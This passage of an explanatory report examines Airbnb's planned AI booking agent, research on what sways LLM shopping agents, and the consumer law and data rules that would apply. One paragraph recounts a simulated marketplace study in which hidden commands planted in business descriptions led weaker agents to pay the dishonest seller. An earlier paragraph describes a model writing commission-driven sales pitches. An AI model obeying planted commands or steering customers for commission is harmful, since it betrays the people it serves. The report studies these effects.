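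Liu's experiment is closer to travel but relies on simulated customers. A small language model, told that the agency earned commission, wrote sales messages for trips. Two other models played travellers and considered each trip twice, once with the sales message and once with a plain description. Of 143 borderline offers, one simulated traveller accepted 11 more with the sales messages, an increase of 7.7 percentage points. The other's acceptance rate rose by 3.5 points, an effect that was statistically significant only in a larger follow-up. We cannot predict from these figures how often sales messages would persuade real guests, but an auditor could use the same method to test a real agent.

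### How AI agents choose among sellers

An agent can also favour some sellers even if none of them pays for it. To test what influences an agent's choices, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time in two rows of four (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). For each of eight product categories, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Three AI models then chose a product for a typical person.

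The table shows what would happen to a product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models discounted advertising but favoured products the shop endorsed. Airbnb awards a similar label, "Guest favourite", so it could strongly influence outside assistants by deciding which homes qualify.

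A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices, though each model favoured different positions. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as one in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position did little to help. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's income could change suddenly without the seller or the shop doing anything.

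More recent work suggests that position affects an agent's choice mainly when the agent does little reasoning. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a low rank hurt a listing less. Some agents tended to overlook listings in the middle, but less so when they reasoned more.

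A website's design can still influence an agent that reasons. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on screens with nudges, such as options selected in advance. The models were highly susceptible, and reasoning changed which nudges worked on them without removing the effect. The models that resisted defaults were mainly the flagship ones. A general assistant booking on Airbnb might therefore accept a pre-selected extra at checkout, as a tired customer might.

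In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked 12 models to choose among five invented hotels. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30. First place in the list was worth about $12 a night, although the models' stated reasons did not include position.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested how 28 models chose among 179 real hotels in New York. Given the same options, the models selected rooms with average prices ranging from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini. Five small models nearly always took the first hotel listed. For one extra point on a ten-point review scale, GPT-5.4 would accept paying about $107 more a night, while GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model from the same company, would accept about $500 more. If Airbnb switched to a smaller model to save money, its guests might start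 seeing more expensive homes even though no one had decided they should.

The two experiments produced different results for hotel chains. Baig and colleagues found a small penalty for belonging to one, while 11 of the 23 models whose preferences Kireyev could measure favoured all five chains in the test over comparable independent hotels. That number fell to seven after Kireyev accounted for neighbourhood. Real brand names may explain part of the difference, since models' training data contains a lot about Hilton and nothing about an invented hotel. The boutique hotels that Airbnb is recruiting could have the same disadvantage.

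### What this means for hosts

If an agent reads listings for guests, a host has to give it facts it can use. "Level entrance, bedroom and shower on the ground floor" is more useful to the Portugal family's agent than "charming seaside escape". Rental Scale-Up similarly advises property managers to replace keywords with specific details and to watch ratings, response times and cancellation rates.

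The experiments support some of this. Ratings had a large effect in every test that varied them, but Baig and colleagues found that a hotel's replies to its reviews made no measurable difference. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents. The new text had no significant effect in three-quarters of cases, though in one case it raised a product's share of sales by 23.6 percentage points. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the model. Hosts with professional help could gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their homes.

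Dishonest hosts might try stronger methods. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. Some businesses added false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, but the hidden commands often led the weaker models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

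The same study found that agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, which gave quick businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. This could affect honest hosts. If Airbnb's agent asked three hosts whether their entrances have a step, a management company with automatic replies would answer in seconds, while someone who rents out one house might be asleep. Airbnb could prevent this problem by having the agent wait until a fixed time before comparing the answers.

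Giving the agent more homes to consider would not necessarily help hosts or guests. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are old models, and the researchers suspected that their market design contributed to the drop. Even so, a shortlist from Airbnb's ranking system could work better than the full list, although the agent would not consider hosts who were left off it.

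Hosts' associations do not appear to have taken a public position on the planned agent. Rental Scale-Up is a trade site whose founder, Thibault Masson, works for a company that sells pricing software, so it does not speak for hosts. It expects hosts to have more trouble reaching a person about damage claims and refunds, and advises them to keep records and ask explicitly for human review. It also expected few bookings from AI booking agents, so it told managers not to reorganise their businesses around them in 2026.

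### Consumer law and liability

Several existing laws will apply to the planned agent from its first day, while others depend on what it can do.

| Law | Main requirement | Does it reach the planned agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law on search results | Explain the main ranking factors and disclose paid placement | Yes, when it shows consumers in the EU a list of homes |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | No unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, for consumers in the US |
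| US rule on lodging fees | Show the total price, including mandatory fees | Yes, when it shows the price of a short stay |
| EU Package Travel Directive | The organiser answers for the whole package | Only if it combines a home with another travel service, such as a flight or car |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A legal basis for using personal data, with extra protection for health data | Yes, but some duties depend on which data it uses and what it decides |

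The EU's definition of ranking covers the prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses. An agent's shortlist should therefore count as ranking, just as a page of search results does. The law is harder to apply to a single recommendation, or to favorable wording about a house that nobody paid to promote. A general ban on misleading practices would still apply, but a regulator would have to show that the advice misled people.

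The Digital Services Act, another EU law, forbids platforms from manipulating users through the design of their screens, except where consumer or data-protection law already covers the practice. Liu points out that the act does not specify a test for manipulation. A 2019 EU regulation gives professional hosts the right to know the main factors in a platform's ranking and whether the platform treats its own services differently. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing that regulation, so hosts may soon lose this right.

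The family lives in Boston, so US law will matter more to them even though the house is in Portugal. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. It is less clear whether Airbnb would have to disclose that its agent favors homes with higher margins if no host has paid for a better position.

Sally Hubbard argues in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, an Open Markets Institute report, that policymakers should either make agents work for their users or ensure that users know when an agent works for a company. Disclosure would be easier to require, but the experiment with e-books gives reason to doubt it would be enough.

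#### When the agent gives a wrong answer

The best-known case about a travel chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

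The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning fits the planned agent well when the agent explains Airbnb's own rules. If the agent promises a refund that the policy does not allow, Airbnb will find it hard to blame the software.

Statements about homes are more complicated. If a host wrongly marked a house as step-free and the agent repeated it, Airbnb could argue that the mistake was the host's. If the agent looked at a photograph and concluded that there was no step, the mistake would be Airbnb's. Rental Scale-Up described a tool, due in May 2026, that could make the two cases hard to separate because it would write a host's description and infer amenities from photographs. The tool could introduce an error into the listing, and the agent could repeat it as the host's own statement. A US law, Section 230, protects websites from many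 claims over content that users supply, but how far it covers text written by a company's own AI is unsettled.

#### When several bookings become a package

A home booked alone is not a package under the EU's 2015 directive. If the agent let a traveller choose a house and a rental car for the same trip and pay for them together, Airbnb could become the package's organiser. It would then be responsible for both parts, even though others supplied them, and would have to protect the traveller's money in case Airbnb became insolvent. Adding an activity to a home booking would create a package only if the activity made up a significant part of the trip's value or was an essential feature of the trip.

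Airbnb might avoid this by sending the traveller to an airline or car-rental website to make a separate booking. But the two bookings can still form a package if Airbnb passes on the traveller's name, email address and payment details and the traveller makes the second booking within 24 hours. Making the agent better at arranging a whole trip smoothly therefore makes Airbnb more likely to become responsible for all of it.

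This gives Airbnb a legal reason to keep the first version limited, at least in Europe. Travellers would benefit from the fuller version, because they would have one company to hold responsible. With separate bookings, a family whose flight was cancelled might get the fare back but still owe money for the house.

### The personal data behind personal advice

Airbnb wants the agent to have information about its guests, and much of what would be useful is sensitive. To plan the Portugal trip well, the agent would need to account for the children's ages, the family's budget and the grandmother's trouble with stairs. The last is health information about someone who may never have used Airbnb.

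Under the GDPR, a company usually needs explicit consent to use health data. A search filter for step-free homes reveals less than a stored note that a particular guest's mother cannot climb stairs, so Airbnb could reduce the risk by deleting the requirement after one search, though the family would have to repeat it the next year. The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Suggesting a list of houses probably doesn't count as such a decision, but refusing a booking because the agent judged the guest risky might.

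The models in Wu and colleagues' test pushed the expensive flight more often to people who seemed rich. An agent could also reveal a guest's budget while talking to a seller. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for a consumer with a written profile, and found that the seller could work out from the conversation alone almost exactly what the consumer was willing to pay. They concluded that better instructions would not fix this, because an agent that faithfully represents someone gives away that person's preferences.

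For the family, the safest design would separate the part of the agent that knows the budget from the part that writes to hosts. A host would learn little about what the family could afford from a message asking only whether the entrance has a step. Airbnb has not announced any plan to use information about a customer's budget to set individual prices, and EU law would require it to tell the customer if it did so. It also has not said whether the company that supplies the agent's language model, which could one day be Chesky's own lab, may keep guests' conversations or train on them.
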